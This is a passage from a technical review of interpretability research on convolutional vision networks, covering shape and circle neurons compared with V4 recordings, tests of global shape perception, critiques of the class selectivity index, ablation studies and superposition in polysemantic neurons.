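The APC formula is incomplete. In *Learning a model of shape selectivity in V4 cells*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2021) used the same 109 recordings to train the last layer of a model that combines many boundary parts, some of which excite the cell and some of which inhibit it. On shapes left out of the training, the model's median correlation with the cells was 0.60. They conclude that V4 cells usually combine more than three parts of an outline, and they describe the match between AlexNet's neurons and the cells as poor. The comparison favours their model, because only their model was trained on V4 responses. Still, it shows that a neuron can fit the APC model as well as a V4 cell does without closely matching that cell's responses.

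### From outlines to object parts

Pospisil and colleagues next took the ten neurons in each layer with the best combination of fit and TI and found which patches from 50,000 ImageNet photographs produced their highest and lowest responses. They then used deconvolution, which projects a response back through the strongest connections to show which parts of the patch contributed to it.

The second-layer results contradicted the description of neurons as selective for boundary shapes. Conv2-113 responded to lines at one orientation, which also occur in a sharp tip at the upper left of a drawn shape. Another second-layer neuron responded as strongly to the texture of a bedspread as to the edge of an object.

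Neurons in the third to fifth layers fitted the description much better. Conv3-020 responded to the upper border of bright things such as flames, and the upper border of dark things suppressed it. This suggests a limit to the comparison with V4, because all the drawn shapes were white on black. A neuron that responds to a bright region with a rounded top would pass the test for a convex boundary, but a dark ball against a bright sky might well suppress it. The researchers expected that black shapes on white would have revealed more neurons with the opposite preference.

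Conv5-144 responded to upward points, mainly wolves' ears and church steeples, so it seems to detect the same shape in at least two unrelated kinds of object. Conv5-161 looks more specialised. The patches that activated it most strongly showed the rounded tops of white dogs' heads, and the eyes contributed to the response.

The drawings also became less effective in deeper layers. In the second to fourth layers, the best photograph activated these neurons about twice as strongly as the best drawn shape. It activated them four to five times as strongly in the sixth and seventh layers, and more than eight times as strongly in the output layer. Among the drawn shapes, the output neurons for ping-pong balls and bathing caps still responded most strongly to those with rounded tops, and the one for the red wolf responded most strongly to those with a dent between two upward points. At that depth,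 shape probably activates a neuron in combination with other properties, such as texture and colour.

### Circle neurons in AlexNet

Several neurons in the middle layers appeared to respond to entire circles. Conv3-334 responded to many kinds of circular object near the centre of its receptive field. Conv4-203, one layer deeper, also responded to circles there, but the image patches that activated it most strongly showed vehicle wheels. The two neurons had similar fits (0.73 and 0.71) and TI scores (0.74 and 0.77). A circular outline entering the receptive field from the side reduced the response of both neurons. For Conv4-203, any kind of circle had this effect, not only wheels.

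Pospisil and colleagues consider Conv4-203's greater specificity consistent with its greater depth. A fourth-layer neuron can combine several third-layer neurons, such as one for circles and others for spokes or dark rubber. Its receptive field is also larger, up to 131 pixels wide instead of 99, so more of the surrounding vehicle can affect its response. One would expect class dependence to arise this way, with general shape neurons in one layer feeding into more specific neurons in the next.

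The evidence for this is only suggestive because it comes from two neurons and the few patches that activate each most strongly. Vehicles may also dominate the strongest patches of Conv4-203 because a wheel is an unusually good circle, with a dark ring, a bright centre and high contrast, just as clocks dominate those of a curve neuron for a similar reason. A test could compare the neuron's responses to vehicle wheels, roulette wheels, dark-rimmed plates and the side of a car with its wheels removed.

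Two of the best-fitting neurons in the fourth layer, both selective for bright circular regions, responded most strongly to the large drawn circle, more than to any of the 50,000 photographs. They are the only neurons in the sample that preferred a drawing to every photograph, and they are a counterexample to any simple rule about depth. The drawn circle is a plain white disc with no spokes, texture or background, so none of these is necessary for a strong response. As with the drawn curves, the result does not show whether the neurons respond equally to circles in photographs of every class.

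InceptionV1's neuron 4a:406, the apparent curve neuron that responds to the tops of cups and pans, falls between a shape neuron and an object neuron in a different way. A round rim seen at a slant appears as an ellipse. If the ellipse is twice as wide as it is high, its left and right ends are eight times as sharply curved as its top and bottom. A neuron that detects the whole rim would respond partially to each of these arcs on its own, which might explain the neuron's puzzling responses at two other angles. Cups and pans may then make up most of its examples only because people usually photograph them from slightly above.

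### A whole circle or its arcs

The APC fit can't establish that a neuron such as Conv3-334 needs a complete circle. Its fitted width for angular position is 171°, the largest value the researchers allowed, so the predicted response depends only weakly on direction from the centre. The formula uses only the best-matching boundary point, so it predicts the same response to a circle as to a shape with one arc of the right curvature in the preferred direction. If that arc is on the opposite side, the predicted response is still 57% of the maximum. Conv3-020 has the same fitted width, although its photographs show only upper borders.

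"Detecting a circle as a whole" could also mean different things for a neuron. Imagine one with inputs from eight curve neurons placed in a ring, each of which outputs 1 when its own arc is present and 0 otherwise. All eight weights are +1. The bias then determines how much of the circle must be there:

| Pattern | Output with bias −0.5 | Output with bias −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole circle | 7.5 | 2 |
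| Circle with one arc missing | 6.5 | 1 |
| Half circle | 3.5 | 0 |
| All eight arcs, each in a wrong place | 0 | 0 |

The neuron depends on the arrangement of the arcs with either bias, but it needs a nearly complete circle only when the bias is −6. Whole circles produce the strongest response in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at the photographs that activate the neuron most can't tell which kind it is. Small-circle neurons in module 3a of InceptionV1 have similar wiring. They combine early curve neurons with a simpler circle neuron from the layer below.

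Off-centre circles suppress Conv3-334, which is some evidence that its response depends on how arcs are arranged, because a shifted circle contains the same arcs in different places. Tests with the 362 closed shapes can't show how it responds to half circles or rearranged arcs.

Psychologists often use "whole" in a stricter sense, where perceiving a shape depends on how its elements are arranged and hardly at all on what they are. For example, people see a circle in a ring of dots, stars or corners. The imaginary neuron above would not meet this standard, because it gets input only from arcs.

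### Circles made of corners and squares made of arcs

The psychologists Nicholas Baker, Philip Kellman and their colleagues tested networks for this stricter kind of shape perception. In the last experiment of *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018), they took six black silhouettes for which VGG-19 ranked the correct label among its five most probable, and made two altered versions of each. One version rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local edges. The other kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth outline.

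| Silhouettes | VGG-19, correct label in top five | People, one-second view | People, unlimited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Sawtooth outline | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

The network's only miss on the rearranged silhouettes was a shirt, for which it gave the labels "sweatshirt" and "bulletproof vest". For the sawtooth silhouettes, the correct label ranked 96th on average. Rearranging the parts had some effect, as the correct label's probability was 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes. The experiment was small, with six pictures and ten people per condition, but the opposite patterns are hard to attribute to chance.

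In a follow-up, *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020), Baker, Lu and colleagues replaced AlexNet's thousand outputs with two and trained it on 16,000 outline drawings of circles and squares in many sizes and positions, keeping a fifth of them for validation. They first let only the last set of weights change, so the network had to use features it had learned from photographs, and the error rate was 1.7%. When all the weights could change, it was 1.0%.

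They then showed the network eight drawings in which the overall shape and the local elements disagreed. Four were squares with sides made of half-circles, and four were circles made of corners. The drawings varied in overall size and element size. AlexNet labelled all four squares "circle" and the two large circles "square", almost always with over 99% confidence. Only the two small circles were labelled by their overall shape. The results were the same whether or not all the weights could change, and the deeper VGG-19 gave the same eight answers.

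The network could rely on local cues because a straight line or a corner was enough to identify every square it had seen in training. So in a second experiment, Baker and colleagues made local cues useless by drawing both circles and squares out of the same elements, which were plain lines, squiggles, clouds and stars. They then trained AlexNet to name the overall shape. It reached 100% accuracy on new drawings of this kind, and it labelled six of the eight conflicting drawings by overall shape, up from two. VGG-19 improved only to four.

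The third experiment suggests that the improvement had little to do with seeing whole shapes:

- The researchers cut up the four drawings that had changed from a local to a global answer, leaving large disconnected fragments. AlexNet gave the same answers as before with no reliable loss of confidence.
- They drew a circle out of fewer and larger corners. AlexNet called it a square with 84.6% confidence.
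- They arranged short lines along a circle or square but turned each line at random. AlexNet labelled 1,350 circles correctly but only 59 squares, so it answered "circle" nearly every time. The paper gives an accuracy of 59.3% on 2,378 drawings. However, it also gives 1,369 drawings of each shape, which makes 2,738, and the accuracy would then be 51.5%, close to guessing.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the retrained network relied on coarser filters, which blur small clouds or corners into a smooth arc and then respond to the arc. They found no sign that the network detected how the arcs fit together. The fragment test used only four drawings, so it could have missed a modest effect. The comparison with people is informal because the researchers tested no human subjects on the circles and squares and took it as obvious that nobody would call such a square a circle.

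### Tests on later networks

The opposing view goes back to *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016), which reported that networks trained on photographs match many human judgements of shape. It found that the networks were sensitive to small changes in shape and to properties such as whether two edges are parallel. Baker and colleagues accept much of this evidence but attribute it to relations between nearby edges.

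They also tested a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on photographs repainted in the styles of various artists. Such training makes texture less informative and increases a network's reliance on shape. After learning to distinguish circles from squares with 97.5% accuracy, this network labelled nearly everything a circle, including rhombuses. That answer follows neither the overall shape nor the local elements, so the result is poor evidence for either account. It also does not support the idea that shape-biased training produces global shape perception.

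*MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, includes a larger version of the silhouette experiment, with 40 silhouettes from each of nine ImageNet classes. In its "Frankenstein" condition, the experimenters mirror the top half of a silhouette and rejoin it to the bottom half, so the figure stays in one piece and keeps most of its local outline. People recognised far fewer of these figures than intact ones. Networks did about equally well on both, even after training that biased them towards shape. Attempts to train them to use the overall shape failed.

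Another test used compound figures, in which small shapes form a large one. In *Global-Local Processing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), ResNet-18 and InceptionV3, a successor of InceptionV1, learned to recognise circles and squares from 3,000 drawings. Both then identified the small shapes more accurately than the large one. A network designed to favour global information was better on the large shapes, with 86% accuracy compared with 56% on the small ones. The local preference is therefore avoidable in an artificial network.

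Networks may need little information about global shape to classify ImageNet images. BagNet classifies a photograph by adding up evidence from small patches, without using their arrangement. According to the review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), BagNet makes errors similar to those of the standard networks VGG-16 and ResNet-152 and is sensitive to similar features.

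Networks have a related difficulty telling the inside of a figure from the outside, which V4's distinction between convex and concave also requires. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) tested whether AlexNet could tell if a dot lay inside or outside a closed figure surrounded by stray pieces of contour. It did no better than chance when only its last weights were trained. When all its weights were trained, it reached 74%, but accuracy fell to about 66% on new kinds of figure, and further tests indicated that it was still not using enclosure. People learned the rule from a few examples. AlexNet's results make it more likely that its "convex boundary" neurons depend on which side of an edge is brighter, as the white shapes on black would allow.

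### Why the recordings and the tests can both be right

Baker's experiments test a network's final answer, while the recordings from Conv3-334 measure a single neuron in a middle layer. A network can contain circle neurons but give them little weight when it chooses a label. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) make the same general point about tests of the output alone. They examined the layers and found that networks encode information about object shape, mostly in the last few layers.

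Baker and colleagues also correlated the activations within each AlexNet layer for pairs of drawings. In the second layer, a plain circle was most similar to a circle made of corners. They suspect this is because the two drawings cover similar pixels, not because the layer represents global shape. From the third layer on, the most similar pair was the circle made of corners and the square made of arcs, which share neither overall shape nor elements. Correlations over a whole layer can't show what a few circle neurons do, since hundreds of other neurons contribute to them.

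The size of the drawings also matters. The largest circle shown to Conv3-334 was 32 pixels across and fitted easily into its receptive field. Baker's large circles nearly filled the image, which is 227 pixels wide in AlexNet, while even the fifth convolutional layer has receptive fields of at most 163 pixels. No convolutional neuron in AlexNet could have covered a whole large circle, so only the last three layers could have assembled one. The two circles that AlexNet labeled correctly from the start were the small ones. Baker and colleagues attribute this to filters that blur the corners into arcs, but circle neurons that receive those blurred arcs would produce the same answer.

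To find out which explanation is right, an experimenter could record from Conv3-334 and the two fourth-layer circle neurons while showing them small circles made of arcs, dots or corners, and the same elements rearranged. If responses fall sharply when the arcs are rearranged but not when dots replace them, that would be evidence of a circle detector in the psychologists' sense. If responses fall in both cases, the neurons detect circles only when arcs form them, which would still be enough to recognise most plates, coins and wheels in photographs.

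## Feature selectivity and class selectivity

ImageNet photographs are labeled by class but not for curves, so researchers who want to describe all the neurons of a network at once usually measure how strongly each neuron prefers a class. They have used the results to argue about whether networks contain object detectors and whether single neurons matter at all. However, a neuron's class preference depends both on which feature it responds to and on how often that feature occurs in each class.

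### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the usual measure from indices that neuroscientists apply to cells. For each photograph, they average the neuron's activations over the whole feature map, and then they average the results over all photographs of a class. If μ_max is the highest of these class means and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes, the class selectivity index is

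(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

The class selectivity index has the same form as the orientation selectivity index, with classes in place of angles. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the index ranges from 0 for a neuron with the same mean activation in every class to 1 for a neuron that responds to only one class.

Take a neuron that outputs 10 for a curve and 1 for anything else, whatever the class. Suppose that there are two classes, and that 90% of clock patches and 10% of fence patches contain a curve. The mean for clocks is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, and the mean for fences is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The index is 7.2/11, or about 0.65, although class has no effect on how the neuron responds to a curve. Calculating the index separately for patches with and without a curve makes this visible:

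| Patches | Mean for clocks | Mean for fences | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.1 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| With a curve | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Without a curve | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A neuron that outputs 0 instead of 1 when there is no curve has class means of 9 and 1, and its index is 0.80. In general, if a neuron is silent without its feature and responds equally to it in every class, the strength of the response cancels out of the formula. What remains is

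(q_max − q_rest) / (q_max + q_rest),

where q_max is the share of patches with the feature in the class that has the most of it, and q_rest is the average share in the other classes. For such a neuron, the index describes the photographs and contains no information about whether the response depends on class.

A low class selectivity index also doesn't establish that a neuron detects a feature regardless of class. Suppose that half of the clock patches and half of the fence patches contain a curve. In clocks, a neuron outputs 10 for patches with a curve and 2 for the others. In fences, it outputs 2 for patches with a curve and 10 for the others. The mean output is 6 for both classes, so the index is 0, even though a curve raises the neuron's output in clocks and lowers it in fences.

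The index is also a poor measure of how much a neuron's activation reveals about the class. Suppose there are a thousand equally common classes, and a neuron outputs 10 for every photograph from 500 of them and 0 for the rest. Its index is only 0.33, but its activation halves the number of possible classes, which is one bit of information. A neuron that responds to a single class has an index of 1 but provides only about 0.01 bits on average, because its output is nearly always 0. Morcos and colleagues pointed out this weakness and repeated their analyses with mutual information, which does count information about many classes, and got similar results.

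With many classes, the index is above zero by chance, because one class always has the highest mean. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs for each of its thousand classes. If a neuron's activations are unrelated to class and their standard deviation is about equal to their mean, the highest class mean will be almost 50% above the average, and the index will be about 0.2. As with the shares of variance, shuffling the class labels gives the level due to chance.

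The index can therefore show that a neuron responds more strongly on average to one class than to the others. It does not test whether the neuron is selective within every class or whether it responds equally across classes.

### Why class selectivity rises with depth

In the networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the index increased with depth. Other measures give the same result. Rafegas and colleagues, who worked on VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, counted the number of classes M among the N = 100 image patches that activate a neuron most strongly, and defined class selectivity as

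(N − M) / (N − 1).

This score is 1 if all the patches come from one class and 0 if each comes from a different class. A random draw of 100 photographs from a thousand classes would contain about 95 classes, so its score would be about 0.05.

Rafegas and colleagues report no class selectivity in the shallow layers, although their introduction lists the "digital-clock" neuron of the second layer as highly class-selective. In the third layer, about 5% of neurons were quite class-selective. In the fifth, more than half had a class selectivity score above 0.6, meaning that the image patches that activated them most strongly came from about 40 classes or fewer. For 20% of the neurons in that layer, the patches came from fewer than 20 classes. Colour selectivity decreased with depth, from 40% of neurons in the first layer to 30% in the second and around 20% in deeper layers.

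By this measure, a curve neuron whose strongest patches are mostly clocks would rank among the most class-selective neurons. If its 100 strongest patches were 90 clocks and one patch from each of ten other classes, it would score 0.90.

In *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sadeghi (2018) took the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron in VGG16's 13 convolutional layers and counted how many belonged to each class. She called a neuron "multi-faceted" if its images were spread over many classes and "single-faceted" if they were concentrated in a few. Deeper layers had more single-faceted neurons and fewer multi-faceted ones. Neurons within these layers were also less alike, with a lower average correlation between their class counts.

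Her score divides the evenness of a neuron's class counts by their concentration. The highest score was 0.63 and the mean was 0.53. A hundred images can cover at most a tenth of the classes, so if evenness is scaled to the number of classes, even a neuron whose images all came from different classes would score only about 0.65. For the most multi-faceted neurons, then, the classes of the images that activate them most strongly are hardly distinguishable from a random draw, which is roughly what one would expect of an edge neuron.

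All three studies find that class selectivity rises with depth, but this trend has two possible causes. Deeper neurons may respond to a feature only in combination with other signs of a class, as AlexNet's wheel-preferring circle neuron may do. Or they may respond to their feature equally in every class, but the feature may be rarer and concentrated in fewer classes. If an edge at some orientation appears in 60% of patches in one class and 50% of patches elsewhere, a neuron that responds only to that edge has an index of 0.1/1.1, or 0.09. If a wheel appears in 20% of patches of sports cars and 1% of patches elsewhere, a perfect wheel detector has an index of 0.19/0.21, or 0.90. Class selectivity would therefore rise with depth even if every neuron detected its feature regardless of class.

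### The dispute over object detectors

An earlier study of networks trained to recognise scenes had called a neuron an object detector if more than 75% of its 60 strongest images showed the same object. By that standard, networks contain many of them. Gale and colleagues, whose Monarch butterfly neuron looked like an object detector only in its strongest images, applied several standards to the same neurons of AlexNet. They tested 233 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer, 2,738 in the sixth layer and 2,239 in the seventh. The verdict depended on the measure:

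| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | As defined above | Above 0.9 for 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons in layer 7 |
| Precision | Largest share of the 60 strongest photographs that belongs to one class | Above 0.9 for 14 neurons in layer 7 |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of a class's photographs that activate the neuron more than any photograph of another class | At most 0.08 |
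| Localist selectivity | All photographs of one class activate the neuron more than any other photograph | No neurons |

Two-thirds of the neurons in layer 7 are highly selective for one class according to the selectivity index, but none are according to the strictest measure. The neuron with the highest recall at perfect precision responds to Monarch butterflies, and has an index of 0.9 and a precision of 0.97. But at least one photograph of something else activates it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photographs do.

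These results are compatible because a neuron with an index of 0.9 can still get most of its activation from classes other than its favoured one. Such an index means that the neuron's mean activation for the favoured class is 19 times its mean activation for the others. With a thousand equally common classes, the favoured class contributes less than 2% of the total activation. For it to contribute half, the index would have to be 0.998.

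Gale and colleagues also showed people images synthesised to activate a neuron and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. People answered "yes" 71% of the time for output neurons, which are trained directly on classes, and about 21% of the time for neurons in the fifth and sixth layers. At least 80% of viewers saw an object in common for only 4.3% of the neurons in the fifth layer and 3.1% in the sixth.

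Even when people agreed on an object, it seldom matched the class with the highest index, and in the fifth layer it never did. Everyone who viewed the images for one such neuron saw dogs, and the photograph that activated it most strongly showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor". The neuron may respond to a dark, glossy surface that occurs in both, or to several unrelated things, and we can't tell which from its index.

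The researchers then examined neurons in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that a method called Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors. This method compares where a neuron fires with outlines that people have drawn around objects, parts, colours and textures. It counts a neuron as a detector if the overlap, measured by intersection over union, exceeds 0.04. On average, the neurons responded more to buses than to other things. However, one of them, in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, had a precision of 0.0, meaning that none of the 60 photographs that activated it most strongly contained a bus.

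Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. This counts against the idea that each object has its own neuron, but not against feature detectors. For example, a neuron that detected orange patches with black veins regardless of class would fail every strict test for a Monarch butterfly detector.

### Switching neurons off

If a network recognised objects mainly through class-selective neurons, removing those neurons should damage it more than removing others. Morcos and colleagues tested this on three networks: a small non-convolutional network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They ablated one neuron at a time by setting its whole feature map to zero, and measured how much the loss on test images increased.

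The most class-selective neurons were no more important than the others. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Removing neurons from early layers also generally did more damage.

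The team also found that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, makes neurons less class-selective while increasing the information they carry about class. They suggested that highly class-selective neurons might harm a network, and that studying single neurons by the images that most activate them might be misleading.

Overall loss and accuracy can hide the effect of removing a neuron that matters for only a few classes. If removing a neuron made a network misclassify every photograph of one ImageNet class and no others, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore measured the drop in accuracy separately for each class in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of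 365 kinds of scene.

One neuron in the fifth layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but reduced accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. The overall drop of 0.2 points equals about 73 points summed over the 365 classes, and these two classes account for 38 of them. Removing a neuron for waterfalls reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing any single neuron in the fifth layer reduced overall accuracy by less than one point, but more than half of these removals reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

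The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will always look dramatic next to their average. For a better baseline, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's activation space and removed one of the new directions, each of which mixes many neurons. The largest drops were smaller than those from removing real neurons, so picking the worst case doesn't fully explain the damage to particular classes. They also removed neurons one after another, each time choosing the one that hurt a given class most. Five removals lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing neurons at random had a negligible effect.

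The most class-selective neurons caused the largest drops for a single class and the smallest drops overall. Both sides were therefore right about what they had measured, and *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) still cites the two results side by side. This explanation is less convincing for Morcos's CIFAR-10 network, where each class makes up a tenth of the photographs and losing one would be obvious in the overall figures. The negative correlation in that network is more likely due to the importance of early neurons with low class selectivity, since removing an edge neuron that serves all ten classes harms all of them.

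Zhou's experiments also included a neuron in the AlexNet trained on ImageNet that responds to trade signs on a white background. Removing it reduced accuracy most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common as objects but often carry lettering. Removing a wheel neuron hurt accuracy for classes in which wheels are important parts. In the network trained on Places, class selectivity predicted a neuron's largest accuracy drop for a single class more strongly than how well the neuron matched a visual concept. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons that match visual concepts spread their contribution over many classes.

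*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar mixture. Some neurons were important for most classes, some for only a few, and others did not seem to matter.

### Training for or against class selectivity

Ablation has two limits as a test of what a network needs. Two neurons may do the same job, in which case removing either one does no harm and both look unimportant. And the rest of the network developed in the presence of the neuron, so removing it afterwards can't reveal whether training could have managed without it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, got around both problems by changing the loss that training minimises:

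loss = classification loss − α · (average class selectivity index).

They averaged the index over the neurons in each layer, then over all layers except the output layer. A negative α penalises class selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. They trained 20 networks from different random starting weights for each setting.

A ResNet-18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, had an average index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With the penalty at α = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At α = −3, the index was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. A neuron with an index of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to the class that activates it most as to the others, and one with an index of 0.12 responds about 1.3 times as strongly. Most of the difference between classes in the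 neurons' average responses could therefore be removed with little effect on accuracy. Accuracy suffered increasingly only when the index fell below about 0.10.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 could lose about 60% of its class selectivity without becoming less accurate. Reducing the class selectivity index by a factor of about 20, nearly to zero, lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. In a version of VGG16, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about one point.

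Rewarding class selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength Leavitt and Morcos tried. The ResNet-18's accuracy dropped significantly at the smallest positive α and fell to about 25% at α = 5. In the ResNet-20, the reward also left many neurons permanently silent, which could have explained the drop in accuracy, but the drop remained when they used a modified ReLU that prevents this.

A network might satisfy the penalty by spreading its class selectivity across neurons. If no single neuron prefers clocks but the difference between two neurons' activations does, the next layer can still use the pair to detect clocks. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations of neurons with the highest class selectivity, and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So the penalty reduced class selectivity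 in most layers but left it recoverable just before the output, where it is needed for classification.

*On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) found that lower class selectivity improved accuracy on images with natural defects such as blur or noise, by up to four points on Tiny ImageNet. But it also made networks more vulnerable to adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes that an attacker calculates to cause a mistake.

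The claim that networks can do without class selectivity needs qualifying for the start of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked ResNet-50s as they trained on ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply in all layers during the first epoch (one pass through the training photographs). It then fell quickly over three to five epochs and levelled off in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

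Ranadive and colleagues found that penalizing class selectivity from the first epoch of training reduced the network's final accuracy, but that applying the same penalty only from the fifth epoch onwards had little effect. In the early and middle layers, ablating class-selective neurons did more harm in the first epochs than later, though always less than ablating neurons at random. In the last group of layers, class-selective neurons were more important than the others throughout training. The researchers suggest that early in training the network is nearly linear and uses crude shortcuts from simple patterns to classes. They regard the class-selective neurons in the earlier layers of a trained network as left over from that stage.

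### Neurons shared between classes

Together, these experiments make it likely that networks rely heavily on neurons that serve many classes. Networks classify well even when hardly any neuron prefers a class, and in the early layers, removing neurons without such a preference tends to harm performance more than removing neurons with one. These results are consistent with early layers consisting mainly of shared feature detectors, but they do not show that the shared neurons detect features. A neuron that responds to an arbitrary mixture of patterns from many classes also has a low class selectivity index.

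The effect of penalizing class selectivity is especially ambiguous. A network could lower a curve neuron's index in at least three ways. It could replace curves with a feature that is more evenly spread over the classes, raise the neuron's output for patches without a curve, or weaken its response to curves in clocks. The third way would lower the index by making the response to a curve depend more on class. Leavitt and Morcos measured only class means, so their results can't show which of these happened, or whether their low-selectivity networks still had neurons for edges and curves.

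Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure feature selectivity and that their results may not apply to it. At least one finding suggests that they don't. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita (2018) found that ablating neurons with high orientation selectivity impairs accuracy more than ablating those with low orientation selectivity. Ablation shows the opposite for class selectivity in early layers. Both results can be true of the same network because an edge neuron can be highly selective for orientation while its class means are nearly equal.

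Research from 2026 still tends to measure either the class or the feature. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a third-layer neuron with a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. Amplifying it to make a network answer "cat" may produce "dog" instead. The paper therefore changes only neurons for which the intended class ranks first, which raised the success rate of such interventions from 58.9% to 76.3%. The two selectivity scores don't show which feature the neuron detects. It might respond equally to fur on both animals and score higher for dogs because more dog photographs show fur at the right scale, or it might respond more weakly to the same fur on a cat.

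*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to assess whether a single visual feature explains all the images that activate a neuron most strongly. The model receives these images with the active regions highlighted. It assesses them together and does not compare the neuron's response to that feature across classes.

No published study seems to have measured a neuron's response to one feature separately within each class. The dataset behind Network Dissection has 60,000 pictures in which people have labelled objects, parts, materials, colours and textures pixel by pixel. A researcher could use it to compare a neuron's response to red on different objects, or to one texture on different animals. The dataset does not label curves, so someone would have to add those labels or use a program to find the curves.

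One could test whether neuron 3b:379 of InceptionV1 detects curves regardless of class by calculating its class selectivity index twice, once over all patches and once over only those that contain arcs of matched size, orientation and contrast. If it does, the second value should fall to the level that shuffled class labels produce. If the second value stays high, the neuron responds to something in those classes besides the arc. ImageNet would supply enough examples even for classes in which arcs are uncommon. It has about 1,200 training photographs per class, so if only 5% contain a clean arc, that leaves about 60 to compare with those in other classes.

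## Neurons that respond to more than one feature

A neuron that appears to detect curves may also respond to something unrelated, which makes it polysemantic. Neuron 55 in module 4e of InceptionV1 (4e:55), for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. According to *Zoom In*, the images synthesised to activate it contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs or shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle shape common to all three. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2016 study by Nguyen and colleagues and a 2020 study by Mu and Andreas that found polysemantic neurons in other vision networks.

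A neuron can respond to things that look different without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way. Over three layers, one set of neurons detects heads facing left and a mirrored set detects heads facing right, each inhibiting the other, and later neurons combine the two. "Dog head" describes everything these later neurons respond to, whereas no single description like this covers both cat faces and car fronts. The distinction depends on which things count as related, and some neurons are hard to classify.

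Polysemantic neurons make it harder to identify features from single neurons, because a test on one kind of image can miss a neuron's second function. They also make circuits harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several features is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from an "ideal" ImageNet classifier, where each neuron fires only for one specific feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. A layer in superposition has too few neurons for this, so at least some of them must respond to several features, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*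 (2026) points out.

Imagine a layer with two neurons, A and B, and three features. A curve makes A output 10 and B output 0. A cat face makes A output 0 and B output 10. A car front makes both output 10, and when two features are present, their activations add up. Three neurons in the next layer can then compute

curve = max(0, A − B),

cat face = max(0, B − A),

car front = max(0, A + B − 10).

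| Patch contains | A | B | "Curve" | "Cat face" | "Car front" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curve | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat face | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Car front | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Curve and cat face | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The next layer can recover all three features from two numbers as long as the features appear one at a time. In the bottom row, a curve and a cat face appear together and produce the same two numbers as a car front, so the next layer can't distinguish the two cases. This overlap occurs in one patch in 10,000 if each feature appears independently in 1% of patches, but in 9% of patches if each appears in 30%. Superposition therefore works best with sparse features, which are absent most of the time.

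Now suppose a researcher studies only neuron A. In photographs without cars, A fires for every curve and nothing else, so it is a perfect curve detector. In street photographs where 2% of patches contain a curve and 18% contain a car front, only a tenth of the same neuron's firings are to curves. The images that activate A most strongly could also mislead the researcher. If a car front made A output 8 instead of 10, those images would show only curves, and car fronts would appear among the weaker activations.

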